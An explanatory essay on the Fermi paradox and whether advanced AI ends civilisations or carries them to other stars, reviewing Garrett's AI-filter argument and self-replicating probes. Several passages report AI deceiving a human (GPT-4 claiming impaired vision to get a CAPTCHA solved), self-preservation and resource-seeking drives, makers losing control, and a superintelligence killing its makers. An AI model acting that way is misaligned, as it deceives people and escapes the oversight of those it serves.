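# Would advanced AI end civilisations or carry them to other stars?

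## The silent sky and the idea of a Great Filter

Astronomers have searched for about sixty years without finding a confirmed sign of technology beyond Earth. This absence is called the Great Silence. The Galaxy has roughly a hundred billion stars and is some ten billion years old, so civilisations have had many places and a long time in which to arise. The Fermi paradox is the tension between this and the Great Silence. Explanations range from life being rare to technological societies not lasting long. Some writers think artificial intelligence destroys civilisations before anyone can detect them, while others think machines are what is most likely to cross the space between stars.

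### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950. *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report by Jones, collects letters from the three other people at the table, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. All three remembered the question. York also remembered Fermi estimating the chances of earthlike planets, of life on them and of humans given life, then how long high technology was likely to last. As York recalled, Fermi concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York thought Fermi then suggested why none had: interstellar flight might be impossible, it might never be worth the effort, or technological civilisation might not last long enough. But York's memory of this part was hazy, and he told Jones to discount it.

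Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never doubted that extraterrestrials exist. Gray traces the phrase "Fermi paradox" to 1977 and persuasively attributes the argument known by that name to other people. His reading of Fermi is less convincing because it relies on the remarks York wanted discounted, and his quotation from York's letter starts just after the calculation.

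The argument proper comes from the astronomer Michael Hart. *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) starts from what he called Fact A, that there are no beings from space on Earth now. He then asked how long a spacefaring species would need to get here. Suppose it sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and each colony later sends out ships of its own. The frontier then expands in a sphere at up to a tenth of light speed and passes over most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If the colonists pause between voyages for as long as a voyage takes, the time roughly doubles, but is still only about 0.01% of the Galaxy's age. Hart did not think energy was a great obstacle either, because he calculated that a fusion-powered ship would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to reach that speed and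 brake again.

Much slower ships could also settle the Galaxy. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) models how settlement would spread, taking into account the motion of stars. As a settled star drifts, it eventually carries its inhabitants within reach of new systems. In the model, settlement crosses the Galaxy in at most about 300 million years, or 3 per cent of the Galaxy's age, even if the ships add almost nothing to this drift.

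So either nobody set out or something stopped everyone who might have. Hart considered explanations of the second sort, including the idea that most technological species destroy themselves in nuclear war. He objected that such an explanation has to hold for every species at every time. One or two civilisations might have blown themselves up, he wrote, but hardly every one of 10,000. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues raise the same objection to explanations that rest on a permanent lack of interest in settling, and call the mistake the "monocultural fallacy". Hart's requirement applies equally to AI, because a technology that ruined even nine-tenths of civilisations would leave plenty that could travel.

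Hart's own argument has gaps. Gray points out that it assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that the Galaxy would stay full for millions or billions of years. The last two assumptions look especially weak. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that if colonies eventually die out and only some systems suit settlers, a galaxy can support a lasting population of spacefarers and still contain large empty regions. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) finds that an unsettled solar system is also compatible with expansion confined to stars smaller and cooler than the Sun.

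Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, replies that this kind of explanation works better for living settlers than for machines. A species looking for somewhere to live must be much choosier than a machine that needs only raw material. In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler had already replaced the colonists in Hart's argument with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. If AI makes such probes practical, the silence becomes harder to explain.

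### A product of small probabilities

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) listed nine steps from dead matter to visible colonisation of the universe: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and a colonisation explosion. The last step seems never to have happened anywhere we can see, so at least one of the steps must be very improbable. Hanson calls that improbable step, or several of them together, the Great Filter.

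If each probability is conditional on the steps before it, the chance that a given star completes the whole path is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

There are about 10²² stars in the visible universe, and no colonisation wave has reached us from any of them, so P cannot be much larger than 10⁻²². This does not require any single step to be extremely unlikely. Hanson's more detailed breakdown of the path has about eleven hard steps, and if each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of passing all eleven would be 10⁻²².

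Humanity's prospects depend on how the improbability divides between the steps it has taken and those still to come. Suppose P is 10⁻²² and only one star in 10²⁰ ever produces a civilisation like ours. Such a civilisation then has a 1 in 100 chance of going on to spread, and the filter is mostly behind us. If instead one star in 100 produces such a civilisation, its chance of spreading falls to 1 in 10²⁰, because the two probabilities must still multiply to P, and the filter is mostly ahead. Hanson thought that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news because it would suggest that our stage is easier to reach and that our chance of going further is therefore smaller.

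AI became part of this discussion almost at once. In September 1996 a correspondent suggested to Hanson that the filter might lie ahead, and that everything could collapse unless AIs were benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems. In an email headed *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) gave the same figure of 1 in 10²⁰ for humanity's chance of expanding if the filter was ahead, and called the prospect "truly terrifying".

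Hanson showed that the time each step took on Earth doesn't show which one is the filter. Imagine a burglar with one hour to pick five locks, whose expected picking times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He nearly always fails. When he succeeds, the two hardest locks take about 0.24 hours each on average, and the third takes 0.20. The hardest lock takes about as long as one ten times easier because he succeeds only if he opens all five within the hour. The same selection affects Earth's history, since humans are here to study it only because every step happened in time.

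Hanson put most of the filter in biology. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at our stage avoids catastrophe, and noted that even this would leave most of the filter unexplained. (A factor of 10⁻⁶ out of 10⁻²² leaves 10⁻¹⁶ for everything else.) AI could therefore be extremely dangerous without being the whole filter, which would require it to leave far fewer than one survivor in a million. Hanson also counted small, self-reproducing machine intelligences among the likely colonists, so in his scheme AI could help a civilisation pass the last step or cause it to fail.

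The filter must be stronger if probes can cross between galaxies. Kipping calculated that self-spreading technology would fill half the universe by today if it arose roughly once per million galaxies. This assumes that it spreads at a tenth of light speed and can start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang.

### The Drake equation

A filter is about whether anyone completes the path. Radio astronomers had a narrower question: how many civilisations are transmitting now? Frank Drake wrote down a way to organise the answer in 1961, for a meeting at the Green Bank observatory:

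N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals others could detect at a given time.

| Factor | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| R\* | average number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year | fairly well measured |
| f_p | fraction of stars with planets | fairly well measured |
| n_e | average number of planets per system with conditions favourable to life | estimated from astronomy |
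| f_l | fraction of those planets on which life develops | guess |
| f_i | fraction of planets with life on which intelligence arises | guess |
| f_c | fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology | guess |
| L | average number of years for which a civilisation sends detectable signals | guess |

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, puts the product of the three astronomical factors at about 0.1 a year. Astronomers often assume that the product of the next three is also 0.1, which is optimistic. The number of civilisations communicating at the same time, N, is then about 0.01 × L, where L is the number of years a civilisation communicates. If L is 10,000 years, N is 100. Garrett thinks AI cuts L to a century or two, which reduces N to one or two.

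Biologists put the middle factors many orders of magnitude lower. If life, intelligence and technology together have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per suitable planet, then N is 10⁻¹¹ × L, and the Galaxy would be empty of transmitting civilisations nearly all of the time even if each one transmitted for a billion years. In that case, AI isn't needed to explain the silence. A short L helps explain it only if civilisations arise fairly often, and nobody has measured whether they do.

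Drake reportedly considered L the most important factor in his equation. Williams (2020), in *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" IX*, cites the historian Rebecca Charbonneau, who connects this view with the atomic bomb and the new possibility of a species destroying itself. AI has taken over much of the bomb's role in recent discussion, but it fits the equation less neatly. As Hanson observed, the earlier factors are probabilities of reaching the next stage, whereas L is the time until a civilisation disappears for good. That definition suits a civilisation that perishes with everything it built, but if its machines outlive their makers and keep transmitting, L also covers the time after the makers are gone.

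The equation also has no term for travel. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe a 1980 correction that multiplies N by up to about 10, which assumes that each civilisation can settle only the few systems within a thousand years' journey. That factor is far too small for anything that spreads as Hart or Tipler imagined.

### What there would be to see

A technosignature is an observable sign of technology. Garrett's examples are narrowband radio transmissions, laser pulses, huge structures passing in front of a star, and waste heat. A probe in the solar system would be one too. Astronomers often sort the more conspicuous possibilities on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use:

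- Type I commands power on the scale of a planet. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, gives about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ watts.
- Type II exploits the output of a star.
- Type III exploits the output of a galaxy.

Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015) puts humanity at 0.7 on a version of the Kardashev scale that allows fractions. The scale measures only energy use, so a civilisation could be very old, very intelligent and spread over thousands of star systems without ranking high.

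Fact A and the lack of signals are also different evidence. Hart's argument is about visitors or their remains here, whereas a radio survey that finds nothing is evidence about distant transmitters. How strong that evidence is depends on how much of the sky, and how many frequencies, the survey covered.

### Surviving, spreading and being detected

Survival, expansion and visibility are separate things, though much of the writing on AI and the silent sky treats them as one. A civilisation can last for a billion years without spreading beyond its own star, or fill a region of the Galaxy with small probes that nobody notices. It can also die within a few centuries and still be detectable much later, because its signals are still travelling or its machines are still running.

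AI could affect each of these separately. For survival, the important case is superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Garrett describes two different disasters. In the first, rival groups hand weapons and decisions to AI and stumble into a nuclear war that destroys both the biological makers and their machines, which is joint extinction. In the second, a superintelligence kills its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus, and carries on. This is replacement, a term that also covers makers who survive but lose control. Replacement leaves a post-biological civilisation, one whose active members are machines, though a civilisation can also become post-biological without any disaster, and its makers may still be around. The two disasters may be equally final for the makers, but they differ for an astronomer because joint extinction leaves no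 one to travel or transmit, while replacement leaves machines that could do both.

AI might either help or hinder a civilisation's spread through space. Machines can survive long journeys that would kill a crew, and Ivliev adds that their builders can accept losing large numbers of them. But Ivliev also reports Sergey Popov's view that rational AI might see no point in large-scale expansion if the motive for expanding is prestige or romance.

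Whether we could detect an advanced AI depends on its behaviour, which nobody can predict with much confidence. It might run powerful beacons for a million years, or gather so much starlight that the waste heat would be detectable. It might equally use little energy and send nothing in our direction, which would shorten the detection window (the period in which our present instruments can pick up a civilisation's technology) even if the civilisation lasted indefinitely.

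Three views of AI and the silence follow from these possibilities. The first is that AI ends civilisations, usually before they spread or transmit for long enough to be noticed. The second is that AI carries civilisations outward, because machines can travel and signal between stars far better than their makers can. The third is that AI civilisations survive, and perhaps spread, in forms that our searches are unlikely to detect.

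## The case that AI ends civilisations before they spread

### Garrett's argument

Garrett, an astrophysicist at the University of Manchester, gave the first view a definite form in 2024. His argument has four steps:

1. Other technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy, and each develops AI and later superintelligence early in its technical history.
2. AI can destroy a civilisation, either as a weapon in its makers' hands or as a superintelligence that no longer obeys them.
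3. Superintelligence arrives before the civilisation has settled other planets, so the disaster catches everyone in one place.
4. A civilisation therefore communicates for only about 100 to 200 years.

Garrett assumes the first step. The one reason he gives for expecting the same trouble everywhere is that technology has never changed this fast before, so all civilisations will probably misjudge what AI is about to do to them.

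The second step covers Garrett's two disasters, an accidental nuclear war and a superintelligence that kills its makers. The war could come first, because AI in weapons reacts so quickly that a small clash can get out of control, even if the AI has no hostile goals and isn't very clever. The second disaster requires an AI that can keep running without its makers. An ordinary AI may depend on them, but Garrett finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would. It might kill them just because they take up energy and space.

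Garrett thinks the makers are unlikely to save themselves by merging with their machines through implants that link brains to computers. A machine would gain little from a biological partner that needs complicated upkeep, has limited processing power and wears out quickly.

The third step in the argument is that civilisations develop advanced AI before they can protect themselves by settling other planets. A civilisation on several planets could lose one and carry on, and the survivors could learn from what went wrong. But spaceflight advances much more slowly than AI. AI research mostly needs computation and data, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and unsolved medical problems. Garrett cites predictions that AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries.

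The communicating lifetime, L, follows from this difference in speed. A civilisation becomes detectable once it can send radio signals between stars, and it falls silent when AI destroys it, which must happen before it settles elsewhere. Garrett's paper estimates L at 100 to 200 years. In an article for The Conversation, he estimates less than 100 years, counting from 1960, when humans could first send and receive interstellar signals, to 2040, when he expects superintelligence to arrive.

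He then puts L into the Drake equation, with the optimistic values for the other factors:

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

If L is 100 to 200 years, N is 1 to 2. The 80 years from 1960 to 2040 would give 0.8. Large radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at once, and Garrett thinks they would have very little chance of detecting so few civilisations.

### Bailey's second species

Bailey (2023) had proposed AI as the filter a year earlier in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, an essay for the American intelligence community. He reached that proposal largely by ruling out other candidates.

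He first sets natural disasters aside, citing a 2019 study that put the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. He doubts that the origin of life is the filter, because that would violate the Copernican principle, the assumption that Earth is a typical planet of its kind. He thinks climate change is too slow, because a filter has to act before an intelligent species can respond. He also discounts nuclear weapons, because they are hard to build, their owners fear retaliation, and humanity has already lived with them for decades. This leaves newer technologies that are harder to control, particularly AI.

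The argument by elimination is weak in several places. We can't infer how often life begins or how often complex cells evolve from a limit on the yearly risk to humans. The Copernican principle doesn't help much either, because any species that asks the question must live on a planet where life arose, however rare such planets are. Hanson's burglar example involves the same selection effect.

Bailey explains a closely related effect himself. Let C be a past catastrophe, P(C) its probability, P(Q) the chance that humans survive it, and E the fact that humans exist. Bayes' theorem then gives

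P(C | E) = P(C) × P(Q) / (1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(Q))

This is never larger than P(C). Suppose the catastrophe strikes 50 out of 100 worlds, and one in ten of those survives. That leaves 55 inhabited worlds, of which 5 have been through the catastrophe. It would therefore appear in only 1 in 11 of the surviving worlds' histories, even though it struck half of all worlds. The same survivorship bias affects humanity's record with nuclear weapons, so Bailey can't take much comfort from our having survived them so far.

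Bailey's positive argument is better. He treats advanced AI as a second intelligent species that will share the planet with its makers. Something like this last happened on Earth when modern humans met the Neanderthals, and Bailey notes that we interbred with them, killed them and possibly ate them. He uses two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to answer the objection that AI need not have an urge to conquer, since that urge is a leftover of biological evolution. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not want anything its makers would approve of. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with quite different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, gathering resources and improving themselves, because these help with almost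 any final goal. Two species can therefore come into conflict over resources without either hating the other.

Bailey also distinguishes the goals that designers give an AI from goals that the AI develops on its own, which can change and are harder to control. His example is a 2023 safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out software) by claiming to have impaired vision.

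The Neanderthal comparison is a single case involving two closely related animals. Bostrom's theses matter more here because they concern agents in general. If they are right, they would apply even on planets whose inhabitants are nothing like us, which gives Garrett's claim about *all* civilisations some of the support it otherwise lacks. But they also imply that an AI that seeks resources has a reason to leave its planet, which is a difficulty for the argument. Bailey accepts this and suggests that the filter might be another species' AI, now travelling from star to star and eliminating biological competitors.

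### An assumed lifetime

Nobody has measured L, and Garrett bases his figure on how fast two unfinished technologies are developing on one planet, then applies it to every civilisation in the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) questions his claim that all civilisations will "probably" misjudge AI, because it draws so heavily on our own outlook. One reader complained below the article that Garrett assumes his conclusion and then fits the evidence to it. That is a little harsh, because Garrett says he is examining a hypothesis. But since he starts from that hypothesis, the agreement between N ≈ 1–2 and the silent sky isn't evidence that AI destroys civilisations.

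The fourth step also doesn't follow from the second. Garrett describes ways AI could destroy a civilisation, but an average lifetime of 100 to 200 years requires that it nearly always does. His paper gives no probability for either kind of disaster.

The signals are certain to end only if a civilisation and its machines both die out. If the machines replace their makers, they might spread into space themselves, as Centauri Dreams points out. For L to stay below 200 years, the machines would have to go silent soon after their makers.

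Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that depopulation is the filter that stops civilisations from spreading. He expects the human population to peak later this century and collapse in less than 500 years, and he thinks the same could happen to other species. In his account, machines would do more and more of the work but would remain tools, and they would stop operating once their makers were extinct. He argues that if machines elsewhere had become conscious, they would have colonised the universe and we would see them. This assumes that many civilisations have built advanced machines, which we don't know. It is also unclear why a machine would have to be conscious to keep itself running.

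The second 0.1 in the calculation stands for life, intelligence and technology together. If the biologists are right that it should be far smaller, say one in a million, then N is only 1 even if every civilisation transmits for 10 million years. This galaxy would have about as many communicating civilisations as Garrett's, where they die young, even though its civilisations rarely arise and no AI filter cuts them short. We therefore can't tell from the number of civilisations alone which of these galaxies we live in.

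Researchers disagree about how small the biological factors are. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the idea that intelligent life had to pass through a series of intrinsically improbable steps. If that criticism is right, civilisations may be common enough for the silence to need another explanation. AI is one candidate, though it would have to end nearly all of them before they spread.

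### Small risks and rare survivors

The danger in any one year needn't be large. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, worked out how a constant yearly risk adds up. He was mainly concerned with engineered germs, but the arithmetic is the same for any cause. If h is the chance that a civilisation ends in a given year, the share still alive after y years is

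(1 − h)^y

and half of them are gone after about 0.7 / h years. With a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, that is 700 years. About 5 per cent are gone within the first 50 years or so. After 56,000 years, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ is left, so a risk that would hardly be noticeable within a lifetime could empty the universe in less than a tenth of the time that Hart allowed for crossing the Galaxy.

But the risk has to continue for all of that time. Sotos argues that the risk from biotechnology could, because the number of possible attacks may be enormous and each may need its own defence. This is much less obvious for AI, because in Garrett's account the danger comes with a transition. A civilisation that builds a superintelligence and comes through unharmed might be fairly safe afterwards, perhaps safer than before. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year for a thousand years and then disappears,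 about 37 per cent of civilisations survive for good.

Even a much smaller share of survivors would upset Garrett's sum, because L is an average and a few very long lives can dominate an average. Garrett doesn't do the following calculation, but it uses his formula. Suppose AI destroys 99 per cent of civilisations after about 150 years, and the remaining 1 per cent transmit for 10 million years. Then

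L = 0.99 × 150 + 0.01 × 10,000,000 ≈ 100,000 years

N = 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

The 0.01 in Garrett's formula is a birth rate of one new communicating civilisation in the Galaxy every century. Over 10 million years that makes 100,000 civilisations, and 1 per cent of them is 1,000.

For N to stay near 2, only about 5 civilisations in a million can survive. L must average 200 years, and the short-lived civilisations already contribute 150 of these. The survivors can therefore add only 50 years to the average, and each of them lasts 10 million years. The table gives the same calculation for other shares.

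| Share that survives for 10 million years | Average L (years) | N |
|---|---|---|
| none | 150 | 1.5 |
| 5 in a million | 200 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,150 | about 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| 1 in 100 | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 million | about 10,000 |

The limit depends on how long the survivors last. If they transmit for 100,000 years rather than 10 million, N stays near 2 with up to 500 survivors in a million, which is still only one in 2,000.

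Such a limit would require AI to destroy about 6 per cent of the remaining civilisations every year, or half of them roughly every 11 years, leaving 5 in a million after 200 years. Someone could believe that AI will very probably kill us and still think this rate far too high.

Garrett's defenders could reply that a thousand civilisations might be compatible with the silence anyway. That would be one for every hundred million stars, and a radio survey of some thousands of stars would probably miss them all. This reply is fair as far as radio goes, but in making it they would give up the claim that a short L explains the silence.

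It also doesn't explain why nobody has come here. If civilisations had appeared at Garrett's rate of one a century for the past five billion years, there would have been 50 million of them. On Hart's reasoning, only one would have had to survive and keep spreading to reach us. In reply to Garrett, Ivliev accepts that AI may destroy or destabilise many civilisations, but argues that it is hard to explain why one that had safely acquired AI and autonomous industry would not send out at least some quiet probes or archives. An AI filter would therefore have to stop almost all of the 50 million, or the survivors must have some other reason for staying at home or out of sight.

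*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) raises a general problem for filters of this kind, which is that no single known lethal effect would work with nearly 100 per cent efficiency, at the same stage of development, on virtually every habitable planet. Gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from space, perhaps come closest, but they may not be lethal enough, and they can strike at any stage. AI fits the timing requirement better, because a civilisation must learn to build AI before its own AI can kill it. AI might also threaten civilisations more universally if Bostrom's theses hold. But neither point shows that it would kill 999,995 civilisations out of a million.

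Garrett has since developed a different explanation. In *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), he argues that accelerating technology shortens the period in which we could detect a civilisation, so civilisations could disappear from our view without dying.

### The race to settle other planets

Garrett seems to have the order right, at least for Earth. When Bailey wrote in April 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of 2032 for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In July 2026 the site's forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. Garrett's date of 2040 is for superintelligence, which many researchers expect to follow general AI fairly quickly.

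Space settlement is much further behind. Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing to take people to Mars, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, ten years after Elon Musk presented the original design. *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026) gives late 2028 as the next real opportunity for a first, uncrewed flight to Mars. On 14 November, the launch tower caught Starship's upper stage for the first time (*Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, Aviation Week, 2026). But a trip to the Moon or Mars also requires refuelling in orbit, which SpaceX had still not demonstrated (*SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15*, The Vanguard USA, 2026).

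Musk's own timetable is far more ambitious. In July 2026 he spoke of a self-sufficient city on the Moon within ten years and thousands of people on Mars in ten to twelve, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*. NASA plans a crewed Moon landing in 2028 and may start work on a lunar station in 2032, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Keine Millionenstädte auf dem Mond*. The same article covers a study that found too little water on the Moon for cities of millions. NASA may therefore begin its first lunar station in the same year that Metaculus forecasts for general AI, and a station that depends on supplies from Earth would not last long if AI ended civilisation there.

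A civilisation may have to take the risk of developing advanced AI before it has settlements on other planets as insurance. Garrett remarks that AI is likely to be a key tool for settling other planets, and Centauri Dreams adds that we might even need superintelligence to work out how to build the infrastructure.

How well settling other planets protects a civilisation depends on the disaster. A nuclear war on Earth would leave a self-sufficient town on Mars standing, and strict quarantine might keep out an engineered virus. Sotos has such cases in mind when he recommends treating each settled planet as a separate civilisation with its own risk. He thinks it would be too demanding to assume that one attack kills them all.

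A superintelligence is different if it can travel. Suppose there are three settled planets, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a lethal superintelligence over some period. If each such AI stays on its own planet, the chance of losing all three is 1 in 1,000. If any one of them can reach the other two, the chance that at least one planet produces it is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

or 27 per cent. The three planets together are now in more danger than a single planet would have been, because there are three places where things can go wrong. The numbers are only an illustration, but they count against Garrett's suggestion that a civilisation could use remote outposts to test advanced AI under controlled conditions. The test protects the home planet only if the AI can't leave the outpost.

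There are reasons to think that an AI could reach settlements on other planets. Another reader of Centauri Dreams argued that superintelligent AIs would get to a space colony before the colonists, since machines can withstand much greater acceleration. An AI might not need a ship, because a program could in principle travel by radio if there were suitable computers at the other end. A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes on average to travel between Earth and Mars. Garrett himself describes machines as especially well adapted to space. He can't easily claim that they could cross interstellar distances with ease but couldn't reach a few settlements in the same solar system.

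Settling other planets might still help against the earlier danger, in which people hand control of their weapons to AI that is not yet superintelligent. It might also give people more time if an AI failed on one planet before it could leave.

### Garrett's call for regulation

Garrett concludes that humanity should bring AI, including its military uses, under strict international regulation as soon as possible, and put more resources into settling other planets. He calls regulation "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve". Governments want the strategic advantage that AI gives them, and some would be tempted to bend the rules even if all had agreed to them. Enforcement is also hard because AI development is spread across a great many research groups, and new advances will probably outpace the rules. Bailey suggests considering a global moratorium on some forms of AI research.

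Garrett's call for regulation is hard to reconcile with his explanation of the silence. If regulation can save a civilisation, some others in the galaxy should have thought of it too, and only a few in a million would have to succeed for his value of N to be too low. If hardly any succeed, regulation is unlikely to help us. Garrett could avoid the problem by dropping the claim that AI explains the silence and arguing for regulation from the dangers he describes on Earth, which don't depend on what has happened around other stars.

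## How machine probes could reach other stars

Hart imagined colonists, who would be very hard to send to another star. They need air, food, medical care and heavy shielding, and on all but the fastest ships they would also have to raise children and hold a society together on the way. Ivliev contrasts them with a machine, which needs no life support, can be small and can lie dormant for most of the trip. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, reaching the nearest star would take more than 400 years. That is about fifteen generations for a crew, whereas a dormant machine would mainly need parts that last that long.

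Builders can also accept a failure rate for machines that nobody would accept for crews. If each probe has a 1 in 10 chance of arriving in working order, and the failures are independent, sending 44 probes gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one arrives in working order.

A probe would need AI because it would have to operate on its own. Even at the nearest star, it would wait more than eight years for a reply to any message it sent to Earth. It would have to find ore on unexplored worlds, repair unforeseen faults and decide when to abandon a site.

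### Tipler's argument

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out how a machine could build a copy of itself. Tipler proposed putting such a machine on a spacecraft. He assumed that any species interested in interstellar communication would eventually develop a self-copying machine about as intelligent as a human, and he calculated that the species could use it to explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years with 1980 rocket technology.

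Cost was the main objection to sending a probe to every star, but probes that copy themselves avoid most of it. *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) quotes Tipler's argument that a civilisation pays for only a few probes, enough to make sure that one copies itself in another system, and the rest follow "with no further expense to the original species". The biologist Ornstein pointed out in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982) that machines are also less fragile than colonists and avoid the cost of supporting them.

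The argument doesn't depend much on the engine, because the Galaxy is old enough for even slow probes to have time to spread through it. Centauri Dreams cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that probes travelling at about Voyager's speed would reach every star in the Galaxy within 2 billion years. It also covers a 2022 paper in which Gregory Matloff found that replicating probes could fill the Galaxy using only the gravity of giant planets, or a solar sail that opens close to a star.

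Tipler inferred from the absence of alien probes that no other intelligent beings exist (*Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, 1981). His inference depends on a second premise, that we would have noticed the probes. Robert Freitas, who designed the first self-replicating probe in detail, rejected the inference as a "sophism" in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985). So one can believe such probes are feasible without accepting Tipler's inference from their absence.

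### From arrival to launch

The space engineer Alex Ellery has worked out more of the practical detail than anyone else in this debate. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, describes a mission that would go roughly like this:

1. **Arrival.** The probe brakes and looks for asteroids and moons with accessible raw materials. It builds small scouting craft to survey the rest of the system.
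2. **Choosing a base.** Ellery favours a large moon. Asteroids have a wider range of metals, but they are scattered over different orbits, and it is hard to dig or handle material when almost nothing has any weight.
3. **Mining and refining.** On a moon like ours, the pale highland rock supplies aluminium and silicon, and the dark plains supply iron and titanium. Metallic asteroids supply nickel, cobalt and tungsten. Carbon monoxide turns nickel, iron and cobalt into gases under different conditions, so the factory can separate them and then heat each gas to recover nearly pure metal. Electric current through a bath of molten salt extracts metals such as aluminium and titanium from their oxides.
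4. **Manufacture.** The factory makes parts, largely by 3D printing, and assembles them into more factory modules.
5. **Copying.** Each new module receives the full set of plans and programs, which it checks for errors.
6. **Launch.** Once there are enough factories, they build and fuel new starships. Some machines stay behind to watch the system or carry out other tasks.

The hardest requirement is closure, Ellery's term for the factory's ability to make everything it contains from what it finds, including the tools that make its tools. A 10-tonne factory that could make 99 per cent of its own mass, but not its computer chips, would need 100 kilograms of chips from home for every copy, and replication would stop when the stock ran out. Ellery proposes designing for simple technology and common minerals, reusing a few basic mechanisms for many jobs, and leaving out exotic materials even if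 performance suffers.

### A factory that copies itself on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education ran a study of automation for space missions, which NASA published in 1982. The study outlined a factory that would build copies of itself from lunar material and industrialise the Moon with robots, according to Ellery (2022) in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*.

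Freitas, one of the study's editors, also proposed sending such a factory on a starship. He took Daedalus, a 1970s British design for an uncrewed fusion-powered ship, enlarged it and added a braking stage. The payload was a 450-tonne robotic factory that would grow to full size after landing. It included power plants, computers, excavators, haulers, chemical processors, a fabrication laboratory, assembly robots, a warehouse, and machines for repair and testing. Ellery thinks modern methods would merge several of these. A 3D printer does some of both fabrication and assembly, and a factory that makes parts when it needs them can do without a warehouse.

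Ellery's 2025 paper gives figures for how quickly a lunar factory could multiply. It starts with a 10-tonne seed and assumes that each module makes two more every six months, so the total triples. After 13 cycles, or six and a half years, there are

3¹³ = 1,594,323

modules, which Ellery rounds to 1.5 million. If each module made only one copy per cycle, there would be just 8,192 after the same time, and reaching 1.5 million would take a little over ten years.

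Ellery's 1.5 million modules would each produce 60 tonnes a year, for a total of 90 million tonnes, more than the American steel industry produces. They would need 3 terawatts of electricity, about as much as the whole world uses. Ellery proposes reactors that run on lunar thorium, because night on the Moon lasts two weeks and solar panels would be useless half the time.

So much industry would also make it possible to collect far more fuel. Daedalus needed 20,000 tonnes of helium-3, a light form of helium, which its designers planned to extract from Jupiter's atmosphere. A thousand flying robots would take 20 years to collect it. Ellery calculates that adding a stage to brake at the destination multiplies the fuel by 38, to 760,000 tonnes. But the lunar factories could build 1.5 million of the flying robots in under two years, and these could then collect the larger amount in six months.

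Nobody has built any of this, and all the other numbers depend on the assumed six-month cycle. A real factory might take ten or a hundred times as long. That would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to industrialise the Moon this century, but hardly at all to Tipler's argument. Even at 50 years per cycle, 13 cycles would take only 650 years, about as long as a probe at 1 per cent of light speed would take to travel 6.5 light-years.

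### What replication would leave behind

Mining by self-replicating probes should leave traces, but Ellery has become less hopeful about finding them on asteroids. In 2022, Ellery suggested looking there for unusual amounts of certain clays left over from processing the rock. By 2025, Ellery thought chemical processing was unlikely to leave recognisable evidence. Natural reactions make the same clays, and a replicator would benefit from wasting as little as possible. Mining scars would also be hard to recognise on the many asteroids that are already loose piles of rubble.

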